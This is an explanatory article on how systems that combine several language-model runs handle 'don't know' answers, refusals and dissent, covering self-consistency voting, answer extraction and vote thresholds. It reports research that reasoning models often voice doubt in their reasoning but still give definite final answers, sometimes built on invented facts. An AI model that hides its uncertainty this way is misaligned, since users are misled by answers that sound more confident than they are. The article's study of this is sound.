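# What happens to "I don't know", refusal and dissent when several AI model instances are combined

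## What it means for a model instance to abstain and for a system to combine instances

A large language model is a program that generates text, familiar to most people as a chatbot. It may give different answers when asked the same question twice. Many AI systems make use of this by running a model several times on a question, or running several models side by side, and then reducing the responses to one answer. That often improves the answer. But some of the runs may have ended in "I don't know", a refusal, or an answer that the other runs contradict, and the user normally sees only the combined result.

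An *instance* is one independent run of a model on a question. Instances may come from one model or from different models. A *combining rule* is the procedure that turns the instances' responses into one output. An *abstention* is any response that declines to give a substantive answer, whatever the reason.

### Why one prompt yields several responses

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random, so that token *i* comes up with probability

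p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Take two candidate tokens with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the higher-scoring token comes up about 73% of the time, and at 0.2 more than 99%. Low temperatures therefore give nearly identical runs and higher ones give variety. A single early draw can matter a lot: a response that happens to open with "In" will probably go on to a date, while one that opens with "Which" will probably go on to ask the user something.

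Operators pay for extra runs because the chance that at least one response is correct rises steadily with the number of runs (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*). Google's Gemini Deep Think, which combines parallel runs with long written reasoning, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a correct response helps only if the system can pick it out, and Xia and colleagues report that accuracy after selection tends to level off as runs are added and sometimes falls. One limit is *correlated errors*, the tendency of instances to make the same mistake on the same question, which means they can agree on a wrong answer.

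There are three kinds of combining rule. A vote groups matching answers and returns the most common one. Under a *plurality vote*, that answer wins even if fewer than half of the instances gave it. Voting works poorly for open-ended questions because it requires answers that software can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. A *judge* is a model that scores or compares the candidate responses and selects one. In a *synthesis*, a model reads the candidates and writes a new answer.

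### Four kinds of minority response

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses the example of asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out. The question is ambiguous because one film of that name came out in 1967 and another in 2006. Suppose ten instances receive it. Six answer 2006, two answer 1967, one asks which film the user means, and the last reaches its length limit before answering.

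The two votes for 1967 are *dissent*, meaning substantive answers that differ from the one most instances give. The request for clarification is a *don't-know answer*, an abstention for lack of knowledge or because nobody could answer the question as it stands. The response that broke off is an *unusable output*, one from which no answer can be read. No instance refused, because the question is harmless. If the user had asked for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, another example from Itai and colleagues, some instances might have produced a *refusal*, an abstention on the grounds that the model should not help.

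The distinction between don't-know answers and refusals roughly follows *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues that traces abstention to the query, the model's knowledge and human values. The first two lead to don't-know answers, and values mostly lead to refusals. The survey also allows for partial abstention, where a model says it has no answer but then guesses anyway. A voting program has to assign such a response to a category.

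A refusal is not evidence that a model doesn't know the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused many questions in sensitive fields, so the testing company Vals AI ran it with a fallback that sent each refused question to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the pair scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, or 56% when refusals were counted as failures. The older model could therefore answer most of the questions the newer one had refused. Such a fallback is also one way for a system to remove refusals from its output.

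The two kinds of abstention are different but linked inside the models. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activations on answerable and unanswerable questions and extracted a direction that separates them. Adding that "don't know" direction to the activations made three models abstain on 78–100% of questions they had previously answered. Asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, one of the altered models replied that there was no record of any such person. When the corresponding direction for safety refusals was added instead, the same model replied that it could not provide information on that. But subtracting the "don't know" direction also made the models stop declining 72–100% of harmful requests. Itai and colleagues also found a component shared by the two kinds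 of abstention in a small Qwen model.

For a combining rule, the different causes of these responses seem more important than the machinery they share, and a rule that suits one response may be quite wrong for another. If one instance does not know a date and nine do, the system can reasonably set the abstention aside, as long as the nine are not all guessing. Their knowledge is no reason to set aside a refusal, because the refusal was not caused by a lack of knowledge. Dissent is a rival claim, which the system can check against the evidence.

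Unusable output carries no opinion about the question, and many systems treat it as an abstention, which can lead to serious errors. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of whether models refrain from calling a software tool when no tool applies. The scoring program could not read one model's output format, so it treated that model's calls as invalid output and its non-calls as correct abstentions. The model scored 0.975 for abstention, while the three models whose output the program could read scored between 0.46 and 0.915. Cut-off responses are not always random, either. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before they answer, tend to write even more when the question is unanswerable. A length limit would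 then be more likely to cut off responses to questions on which the model should abstain.

Even complete responses are hard to classify. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) classified the same replies from one model in two ways. A grader counted 20% as abstentions, while a rule that detected explicit declarations counted 1%. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), models with no documents to consult denied the question's premise in 32.4% of their responses to unanswerable questions. A reply such as "There was no such event" could count as an abstention or as a substantive answer. One remedy is to fix the wording in advance, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) did by training a model to put the literal words "I don't know" in its final-answer slot, where a program can find them by exact match.

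### What can happen to an abstention

A combining rule *preserves* a minority response if removing that response would change the final output or its stated confidence, and *erases* it otherwise. In the *Casino Royale* example, one instance's response was a question about which film the user meant. A plurality vote returns 2006 with or without that response, so if the system reports only the date, the vote has erased the only response that showed the ambiguity.

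An abstention can meet with four fates:

- It decides the output. Under a rule that lets one request for clarification stop the process, the system would ask the user which film they meant.
- The output reports it. The system might answer 2006 and add that an older film has the same title.
- It lowers the stated confidence. Many systems use the *agreement share*, the share of instances that gave the winning answer, as a confidence score. Six out of ten gives 60%, provided that the rule keeps the abstention in the denominator.
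- It vanishes, and the user reads "2006" and nothing else.

A lower confidence score is useful only to the extent that the system is well *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. For example, about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence should be correct.

A system can also abstain when none of its instances did. If five instances answer 2006 and five answer 1967, a rule that requires more than half the votes returns no answer. The *vote threshold* is the minimum number or share of instances that must agree. Raising it lowers *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers, but may raise *selective accuracy*, the share of those answers that are correct.

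Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested such a rule in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, using questions about images and long documents. They had made about half the questions unanswerable, for example by masking part of an image or hiding a page. They drew ten responses to each question from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the system abstained whenever no answer had a majority. On the documents, it abstained on 69% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 17% for a single run, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 67% to 41%. On the images, it abstained on only 17% of the unanswerable questions.

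Madhusudhan and colleagues also built a system in which one model answers and a second, the verifier, can replace the answer with "I don't know". The verifier overrode the answering model in 27–52% of cases. Without the verifier, abstention on unanswerable questions dropped back to single-digit percentages, so almost all of the system's caution came from its design.

### How often single models abstain when they should

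A rule for combining instances can preserve only what they express, and for a long time they expressed very little doubt. The standard reference is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, first released in June 2025), which assembles 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others omit a detail that the answer depends on. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A separate model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

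The 20 models in the study ranged from near-perfect abstention on one set of questions without known answers to almost none on a medical set. Larger models were barely better at abstaining. For example, Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

Kirichenko and colleagues' most surprising result was that reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through a problem step by step to a correct answer, cut abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written deliberations but still gave definite final answers, sometimes relying on facts they had invented to fill the gap. Most rules for combining instances use only the final answers, so they miss this doubt. Allowing more deliberation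 generally raised accuracy but left abstention the same or made it worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward favours confident answers, which fits the argument of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that training and tests reward guessing.

The models in that study are now old, but later work supports the finding on reasoning, at least for smaller models. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested reasoning models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Even when the prompt warned that information might be missing, the models abstained less reliably than human participants, and reasoning training had widened the gap between answering and abstaining. The models typically identified the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. Training aimed at the problem does help. *Abstain-R1* (2026)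 brought a model with 3 billion parameters level with much larger ones on unanswerable questions.

Results for stronger models depend heavily on the task and the prompt. In the image and document tests of Madhusudhan and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on only 1–17% of unanswerable items under an ordinary prompt. A prompt that spelled out consequences for wrong answers raised this to 37–71%, but lowered accuracy on the answerable items by one to seven percentage points. Apparently the models were already unsure about some of the items they answered under the ordinary prompt. Abstaining correctly is easier with plain text. On SQuAD 2.0, where a model must answer from a short passage, *SAGE-QA* (2026) found that frontier models answered 8.5–11.3% of the questions they should have declined, compared with 28.9–51.1% for open models without extra training.

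The most current figures for factual recall come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions. When the first version appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On the current, harder version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so nearly all of its responses that are not correct are abstentions or partial answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the most correct answers, at 79%. Its net score of 67 (correct minus wrong) implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong and about 9% are partial answers or abstentions, which puts its hallucination rate above 50%. Newer models are not always more cautious. The Decoder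 reported that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than its predecessor did, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

All these rates are averages over many questions, whereas a combining rule works on one question at a time. Suppose a model abstains on 10% of unanswerable questions. If each run has an independent one-in-ten chance of abstaining on each of these questions, ten instances will produce at least one abstention about 65% of the time. Those abstentions will nearly always be outnumbered, so the combining rule will determine whether the user learns of them. If instead every run abstains on the same tenth of the questions, no instance abstains on the rest, and the combining rule has no abstentions to preserve there.

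## How a vote counts an instance that gives no answer

The standard way to take a plurality vote over a language model's responses is *self-consistency*. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed it for questions with a definite answer. Voting over 40 responses per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method relies on many lines of reasoning leading to the right answer, while mistakes tend to scatter across different wrong answers. An instance that declines to answer gives neither a right answer nor a wrong one, so the vote needs a rule for it. Often nobody chooses that rule deliberately, and it follows from how the software extracts answers.

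### Self-consistency step by step

1. Sample. The system sends the same prompt to the model many times, at a temperature high enough for the reasoning to vary. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7.
2. Extract. A program finds the final answer in each response and discards the reasoning.
3. Normalise. The program puts the answers into a standard form, so that "18" and "$18" match.
4. Count. Each instance casts one vote for its answer.
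5. Return the answer with the most votes. Ties need a further rule, such as a random draw.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the procedure as a formula:

â = argmax_{a ∈ A} Σ_{k=1}^{N} 1(Extract(y_k) = a)

*N* is the number of instances, *y_k* is the *k*-th response, and *A* is the set of possible final answers. The function **1** equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if false, so the sum is the number of votes for answer *a*.

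Wang and colleagues assume that every answer comes from a fixed set *A*, such as the options of a multiple-choice question. If *A* has no entry for "don't know", an instance that abstains adds zero to every total, and the other instances decide the vote. If *A* includes "don't know", it is counted like any other answer and can win.

### How extraction loses an abstention

Wang and colleagues used two rules to extract answers. For arithmetic, their program took the first number after the words "The answer is". For commonsense questions, it took the whole string after those words. If an instance ends with "The answer is unknown", the arithmetic rule finds no number, so that instance's vote is missing, while the commonsense rule returns "unknown", which the vote can count as an answer.

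Partial abstentions are handled worse. An instance might write that the problem leaves out a price but that its guess would be 18. The arithmetic rule extracts 18, so the guess counts as a full vote, and no later step can recover the abstention.

Voting software usually drops whatever the extraction step could not read. Scorio, a Python library for combining responses, excludes empty entries from all of its selection rules. Its majority vote returns no answer only if every entry is empty. If 99 out of 100 instances abstain and their entries are empty, the function returns the remaining instance's answer without reporting how many entries it skipped. But if the extraction step passes on the words "I don't know", the function counts them as an ordinary candidate, because it accepts any text as an answer. Whoever writes the extraction step therefore decides how the vote treats abstentions, perhaps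 while thinking only about numerical answers. The same is true of lm-evaluation-harness, a tool for testing language models, where users can chain a pattern-matching step to a step that returns the most common response.

A don't-know answer, a refusal and a response that broke off all look the same if no answer can be extracted from them. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) counts every such response as an abstention. Some of these responses may contain answers that the extraction missed. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) compares two ways of extracting mathematical answers from a small Qwen model's responses. One used a parser that handles mathematical notation, and the other kept only the last answer that the model had put in a box. The second method left 36.5% of the responses without a usable answer and cut the accuracy of a nine-vote plurality from 54.9% to 37.4%.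 With a further-trained version of the same model, which nearly always boxed its answers, the two methods gave almost the same accuracy.

Normalisation can leave equivalent answers counted separately. On one problem in that study, four responses gave the correct answer as 11/2 and nine gave it as 5.5, and the program treated these as different answers. Don't-know answers are probably more likely than numbers to be split this way, because they can be worded in so many ways. Suppose six instances out of ten abstain in six different wordings and two others answer A. If the program matches exact strings, A wins with two votes against one for each abstention, although most of the instances abstained.

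### Four ways to count it

Suppose ten instances receive a question. Four say A, three say B and three say they don't know. Assume that extraction has worked and the system has all three abstentions in front of it. It can do any of the following:

| Treatment of the three don't-know answers | Support for A | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 4 of 7 votes | A |
| Make "don't know" an option of its own | 4 votes, against 3 and 3 | A |
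| Count them as one shared wrong answer | 4 votes, against 3 and 3 | A |
| Keep them in the denominator only, and require more than half | 4 of 10 instances | No answer |

Dropping the three abstentions, or erasing them in the terms of the previous section, turns A's plurality of 40% into a majority of 57%. A system that requires a majority of the votes cast would then answer A, and one that reports the agreement share would look more confident than if it had kept the abstentions in the denominator.

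If "don't know" counts as its own option, the system still answers A, but by only one vote. Had one of the four A instances abstained, the system would have abstained too, with four votes for "don't know" and three each for A and B. Under the dropping rule, the same change produces a tie between A and B, and the system still answers.

The third treatment applies only in testing, since a live system has no way to identify wrong answers. It counts votes the same way as the second, but when the non-answers win, the scorer records an error instead of an abstention. That may be reasonable for a benchmark that reports only accuracy, but it gives the same mark to a system that gives no answer and one that misleads the user. A scorer could also count each non-answer as a separate wrong answer with one vote, which makes the non-answers much less likely to beat A.

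Under the last treatment, "don't know" cannot win, but it raises the number of votes an answer needs. A has four votes out of ten and would need six. Removing one or two of the three abstentions would still leave A without a majority, but removing all three would give it four votes out of seven, and the system would answer. This is the simplest case of a vote threshold, which a later section covers.

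Another approach changes what an instance can put on its ballot. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) had each instance rank several answers by likelihood, then counted the rankings with election methods. With eight responses per question, this raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy over six tasks from 60.1% to about 65%. An instance that is undecided between A and B can rank both above the other answers. But the ballots in the paper's examples have no option for "don't know", so an instance with no idea still has to rank something.

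### What more samples do

Under a plurality vote with "don't know" as an option, a larger panel can be less cautious than a smaller one, even though it will contain more abstentions.

Suppose each instance independently answers A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.3, and "don't know" with probability 0.3. In a panel of three, "don't know" gets at least two votes 21.6% of the time. Another 21.6% of panels split three ways, and a random draw picks "don't know" in a third of them, which adds 7.2%. The system therefore abstains 28.8% of the time, slightly less than the 30% for a single instance. As the panel grows, the vote shares settle near 40%, 30% and 30%, and "don't know" comes first less and less often.

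If "don't know" has the probability of 0.4, and A and B have 0.3 each, the same arithmetic works in the opposite direction:

| Number of instances | System abstains if "don't know" has probability 0.3 | System abstains if "don't know" has probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 28% | 45% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% |
| 40 | 17% | 66% |
| 100 | 9% | 81% |
| 400 | under 1% | over 98% |

With enough samples, the vote returns the model's most likely response to each question, so a large panel abstains almost only on questions where that response is "don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of abstaining on every question, and some answer is always more likely than that, a large panel almost never abstains. If the model instead always abstains on 30% of the questions and never on the rest, the panel also abstains on 30%.

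If the system instead drops abstentions, it gives no answer only when every instance abstains. If each instance abstains with probability 0.3, that happens in about 0.2% of panels of five and about six in a million panels of ten. Even when "don't know" is the most likely response, at 0.4, a panel of ten answers 99.99% of the time, and its answer is equally likely to be A or B. A third rule requires more than half of all ten instances to agree on an answer. With probabilities of 0.4 for one answer, 0.3 for the other and 0.3 for "don't know", this rule gives no answer about 79% of the time, compared with 25% when "don't know" is an option and almost never when the system drops abstentions.

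The same mechanism amplifies wrong answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared the accuracy of a 64-vote plurality with that of a single response, using small models on graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on most of the problems, because the model's most likely answer was wrong and more samples made that answer more likely to win. If the most likely response is wrong and "don't know" comes second, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong and less likely to abstain.

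### How much the counting rule changes accuracy

Gui and colleagues worked out exactly what dropped abstentions do to a vote. Suppose a researcher has stored *n* responses to a question, of which *a* contain no usable answer and *N = n − a* do. The researcher draws *k* of them at random and holds a vote. The probability that exactly *v* of the *k* cast a vote is

w_v = C(N, v) · C(a, k − v) / C(n, k)

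where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The accuracy of the vote is the accuracy with *v* votes, averaged over all values of *v* with these weights. A draw in which every response abstains scores zero.

For draws of three from the panel of ten, the formula gives only a 29% chance that all three instances vote. Two vote in 52.5% of draws, a single instance decides the result in 17.5%, and nobody votes in just under 1%. If A is the correct answer, the vote is right in 58% of draws. That falls to 43% if "don't know" counts as an option or as a shared wrong answer.

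The smallest example in the paper has three responses, one correct and two abstentions, and all three go into the vote. If the system drops abstentions, the correct answer always wins. If the other two had been wrong answers, the best possible case would have been a three-way tie, which gives the correct answer a one-in-three chance of winning. A single wrong answer would also always win against two abstentions, because the rule counts only the instances that answer.

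Another of their examples shows why grouping matters. In a pool of 20 responses, eight are correct, and the vote uses nine responses drawn at random. If the pool's other 12 responses all give the same wrong answer, the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If they give 12 different wrong answers, it is right 97.8% of the time. Now suppose those 12 are non-answers. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if they count as one shared wrong answer, 97.8% if each counts as a separate wrong answer, and 99.9% if they are dropped, since a single correct response in the draw is then enough.

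How a vote counts non-answers matters more when they are common. Gui and colleagues found that counting unusable outputs as one shared wrong answer changed accuracy by at most 0.30 percentage points on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, where such outputs were rare. When they repeated the comparison on older stored responses from two models, 22.64% of the responses were unusable, and accuracy changed by up to 49.11 points.

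That largest gap came from Vicuna-13B on a task with only two possible answers. Its single responses were correct 28% of the time. A nine-vote plurality was correct 68% of the time when it dropped unusable outputs, and 19% of the time when it counted them all as votes for the same wrong answer. Guessing between two answers would be correct 50% of the time, so single responses probably scored low mostly because many had no readable answer. With the other old model, code-davinci-002, the gap was below two points on nine tasks out of ten and 15 points on the tenth. The extreme result is more relevant to weak models that often break the expected format than to current ones. Still, two teams could each apply what they call a majority vote to the same stored responses and report 68% and 19%.

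The rule can vary even within one study. Gui and colleagues counted an output without a valid letter as an abstention on multiple-choice questions, but on mathematics problems they counted every unreadable output as a vote for a single failure category, treated like any other answer. They state both rules and recommend that others report theirs. Recording the number of unusable outputs also makes results easier to check. If the log of a nine-vote test shows only how many responses were correct, the true voting accuracy on one large benchmark could lie anywhere in a range 16 to 33 points wide. Adding the count of unusable outputs narrowed the range to a width of 11 to 21 points.

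### When non-answers win the vote

Ali (2026), by contrast, allowed non-answers to win the vote in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*. He drew 24 responses per question from each of ten models with downloadable weights. He counted each response without a usable answer as a *null vote*, which could win the plurality but was never scored as correct.

On multiple-choice science questions, between 0% and 10.6% of a model's responses were null votes, mainly because its reasoning had reached the length limit. In a digital forensics test, where each model used software tools to search disk images and records of network traffic and then wrote a free-text answer, between 25.3% and 96.6% of attempts ended without an answer, depending on the model. The rule for counting null votes can therefore decide most of the results when models work as agents, even if it hardly matters when the same models take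 a multiple-choice exam.

The two models that abstained most in the forensics test scored 0.0% after the vote. GPT-OSS-20B had been right in 1.1% of its single attempts and DiffusionGemma-26B in 0.8%, so voting removed their few correct answers, but it removed more errors. GPT-OSS-20B left 96.6% of its attempts unanswered and got about 2.3% wrong, while DiffusionGemma-26B got about 9% wrong. If Ali had dropped the null votes, both systems would have answered more questions, probably with mostly wrong answers. A score that counts a missing answer as an error doesn't show the benefit of avoiding those wrong answers.

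Seven of the ten models gained from voting in spite of their null votes. GLM-4.7-Flash abstained on 76.1% of its attempts, yet its accuracy rose from 9.2% to 12.8%. That would be practically impossible if about three in four instances had abstained on every question, because null votes would then have won nearly everywhere. The abstentions must have been concentrated on certain questions, while on others most instances answered. (Ali's scoring helped somewhat, since it merged all correct free-text answers into one category, which a live system could not do.)

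### Abstentions that the prompt causes

Losing an abstention matters only if it reflected real doubt, and some abstentions do not. To count "don't know" reliably, a designer would normally list it as an option in the prompt. Ling, Liu and colleagues found in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (first released in 2025, revised in 2026) that listing the option can itself cause abstentions.

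In one experiment, three commercial models, among them DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano, answered logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Every problem had a definite answer. When the prompt added "Unknown" as a third choice, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". The extra option made little difference on four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions.

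Ling and colleagues then removed the "Unknown" option from the problems on which the models had abstained. The models answered about 66% of them correctly, and the researchers concluded that the abstentions reflected a bias more than an inability. That may be too strong, because a guess on a true-or-false problem is right half the time. The models would score about 66% if they could solve a third of the problems and guessed on the rest. On that reading, most of the abstentions reflected real doubt, but a substantial minority were on problems the models could solve. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer, so the choice does carry some information.

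The models' own explanations don't help to separate the two cases. When the models were asked why they had abstained, 94.6–100% of their explanations were that the problem was unanswerable, when it was not. Their written reasoning may help a little more. A separate classifier found the correct conclusion in the reasoning of 40.6% of the abstaining responses. The classifier is imprecise, though, and failed to recover the correct answer from about a third of responses even when the prompt had no "Unknown" option. Abstaining after reasoning to a correct conclusion is the reverse of what Kirichenko and colleagues found in reasoning models, where the reasoning contained doubt that the final answer left out.

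Drawing more samples will not cancel out these abstentions. When Ling and colleagues drew three more responses to each problem on which a model had abstained, it abstained all three times on 66.1% of them. If the draws had been independent, each with the model's overall abstention rate, the figure would have been 8.2%. Raising the temperature made little difference. On such problems "don't know" is the model's most likely response, so a larger panel that counts it as an option will abstain more often, as the right-hand column of the table above shows. If the system drops abstentions instead, the few instances that did answer decide the result. To find out which rule is better for a given task, a designer can do as Ling and colleagues did and rerun the abstained questions without the "don't know" option, then check how often the answers are right.

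## Vote thresholds that turn disagreement into an abstention

The ten-instance panel in the previous section produced no answer under a rule that required more than half the votes. With any vote threshold, the system returns the leading answer only if that answer gets at least the number of votes the operator set in advance.

A vote threshold can make the system abstain even when every instance gave an answer. When ten instances split evenly between 2006 and 1967 for *Casino Royale*, as in the first section, the user learns that the system is unsure but not why, because no instance asked which film the user meant.

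A threshold, like a plurality vote, can also erase an instance's explicit abstention. An abstention changes the output only when the leading answer is close to the threshold. It then has the same effect as a dissenting vote, a refusal or an incomplete response, because each leaves the leading answer with one vote fewer. A single abstention is certain to block the answer only if the rule requires unanimity.

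### A model of agreement and error

Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, worked out how a threshold behaves when the instances are independent runs of one model. For any question, each instance gives the correct answer, the most popular wrong answer, or one of the other wrong answers. Two numbers describe the question:

- *Bewilderment* (η) is the probability that an instance gives one of the other wrong answers, which scatter. Guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar is a bewildering question.
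- *Deceptiveness* (δ) is the probability that an instance picks the popular wrong answer, given that it avoids the scattered ones. Counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" was a deceptive question for many models.

An instance is therefore correct with probability p_C = (1 − η)(1 − δ) and gives the popular wrong answer with probability p_I = (1 − η)δ.

Now *n* instances vote and the threshold is *k*. The system returns the correct answer if it gets at least *k* votes and more votes than the popular wrong answer. It returns the popular wrong answer in the reverse case. Otherwise, or if the two tie, there is no consensus and the system abstains. The model assumes that scattered answers never win. The probability of a correct output is

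P(C) = Σ_{c=k}^{n} Σ_{i=0}^{min(c−1, n−c)} [n! / (c! i! (n−c−i)!)] · p_C^c · p_I^i · η^(n−c−i)

where *c* and *i* are the votes for the correct and the popular wrong answer. Swapping the two answers gives P(I), the probability of a wrong output. Coverage, which the paper calls yield, is P(C) + P(I). Selective accuracy, which it calls trust, is P(C) / (P(C) + P(I)). The paper reserves "accuracy" for P(C) itself, so an unanswered question counts against accuracy but not against trust.

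Take a question with η = 0.2 and δ = 0.25. Each instance is correct 60% of the time, gives the popular wrong answer 20% of the time and gives a scattered one 20% of the time. A panel of five then behaves as follows:

| Votes required | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | 9.2% | 10.6% | 89.8% |
| 2 | 79.8% | 9.0% | 11.2% | 89.9% |
| 3 | 68.3% | 5.8% | 26.0% | 92.2% |
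| 4 | 33.7% | 0.7% | 65.6% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.03% | 92.2% | 99.6% |

Going from three votes to four removes almost nine in ten of the wrong answers, but also half of the correct ones.

### What a higher threshold and a larger panel can do

Raising the threshold cannot increase the number of correct answers. A correct answer that wins with four votes would also have won under a three-vote rule, so the looser rule gives every correct answer that the stricter one does. The same is true of wrong answers. Selective accuracy therefore improves only if the higher threshold removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones.

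Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, turned that condition into a formula. Let *p* be the accuracy of the vote before any abstention. Let S_cor be the share of its correct answers that survive the threshold, and S_err the share of its wrong answers that do. Their result simplifies to

gain in selective accuracy = p(1 − p)(S_cor − S_err) / coverage

In the example above, raising the threshold from one vote to four keeps 42% of the correct answers and 7% of the wrong ones, which increases selective accuracy by about eight points. If the two shares were equal, selective accuracy would stay the same however often the system abstained, and it would fall if a larger share of the wrong answers were kept.

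That happens on deceptive questions. Raising δ from 0.25 to 0.75 in the example swaps the columns for correct and wrong answers. With four votes required, the system still answers 34% of the time, and 98% of those answers are wrong. If one question in ten is like this and the other nine are like the original, selective accuracy rises from 82% with one vote required to just under 90% with five. It can't go higher, because requiring unanimity removes both kinds of question at the same rate.

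Adding instances doesn't help with deceptive questions either. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues prove that, with a threshold of one vote, the probability of a correct output approaches 1 as the panel grows if δ is below one half, and approaches 0 if δ is above it. Bewilderment affects only how fast the probability approaches its limit. As the previous section showed, a large panel returns the model's most likely answer, which is wrong when δ is above one half. Raising the temperature doesn't seem to help, because in their tests it made the answers more varied but rarely changed which one won. Using different models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes, but Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found that a panel of models from several developers still agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 3% of a set of graduate-level science questions.

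The effect of panel size on coverage depends on how the operator sets the threshold. If the threshold is a fixed share of the votes, a very large panel almost always answers when the leading answer's probability is above that share, and almost never when it is below. For example, if each instance has a 60% chance of giving the leading answer, such a panel would almost always answer under a simple majority rule and almost never under a 70% rule. If the threshold is unanimity, each added instance makes agreement less likely. Five instances would all give that same answer 7.8% of the time, and ten would do so 0.6% of the time.

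### Results on arithmetic and clinical notes

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues tested the idea with Meta's 2024 Llama 3 models. In the first experiment, 50 instances of the 70-billion-parameter version solved arithmetic problems without showing their work. The researchers kept only responses that were a single whole number, so unusable outputs did not count against agreement. Raising the threshold increased selective accuracy from 0.61 to 0.88 on multiplication and from 0.48 to 0.65 on expressions that mixed several operations. Voting gave no more correct answers than a single instance did.

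When the model could write out its reasoning, it solved much harder problems. Voting in this setting produced more correct answers than a single instance did, and strict vote thresholds still raised selective accuracy (the share of answered questions that were correct) further.

The second experiment is closer to a practical use. The researchers had instances of the 8-billion-parameter version extract three facts about each patient's heart before the operation from 500 reports by cardiac surgeons and anaesthesiologists at two Philadelphia hospitals. They checked the answers against labels that people had assigned after reading the reports.

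| Fact extracted | Correct, single instance | Correct, with voting | Selective accuracy, strict threshold | Reports left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of blood pumped out per beat | 94% | 94% | 98% | at least 4% |
| Severity of mitral valve narrowing | 85% | 89% | 94% | at least 5% |
| Severity of mitral valve leakage | 70% | 74% | 93% | at least 20% |

The last column is calculated from the others. No threshold can yield more correct answers than the most permissive vote, which was correct on 74% of the valve leakage reports. If 93% of the answers under the strict threshold were correct, the system answered at most 74/93 of the reports, or about 80%, and left at least about 20% unanswered. By the same reasoning, at least 31% of the multiplication problems and 26% of the mixed arithmetic problems went unanswered.

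Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues describe the loss of coverage as relatively modest, which may be true for the first two clinical facts. For valve leakage, someone would have to read at least one report in five by hand. That is still far less work than reading them all, but 7% of the answers that passed the strict threshold were wrong.

### Choosing the threshold

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed an early method in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*. They defined the *plurality index* as the number of votes for the most common answer among *k* responses, and the system abstains if the index is less than τ·k. They fitted τ, a number between 0 and 1, on a separate set of questions with known answers. They chose a related threshold, on token probabilities, to minimise the number of correct answers withheld plus the number of wrong answers released. That criterion treats the two mistakes as equally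 bad, which would be a poor choice for clinical notes.

The fitted threshold worked well in some cases and badly in others. With ChatGPT, the system made the right decision (answering when it was correct, abstaining when it would have been wrong) on 74.3% of questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. On a propaganda-detection task it did so only 44.0% of the time, worse than nearly every other method compared. With Llama 2, the same method reached 76.0% on the propaganda task. A fitted threshold evidently needs checking for each combination of model and task.

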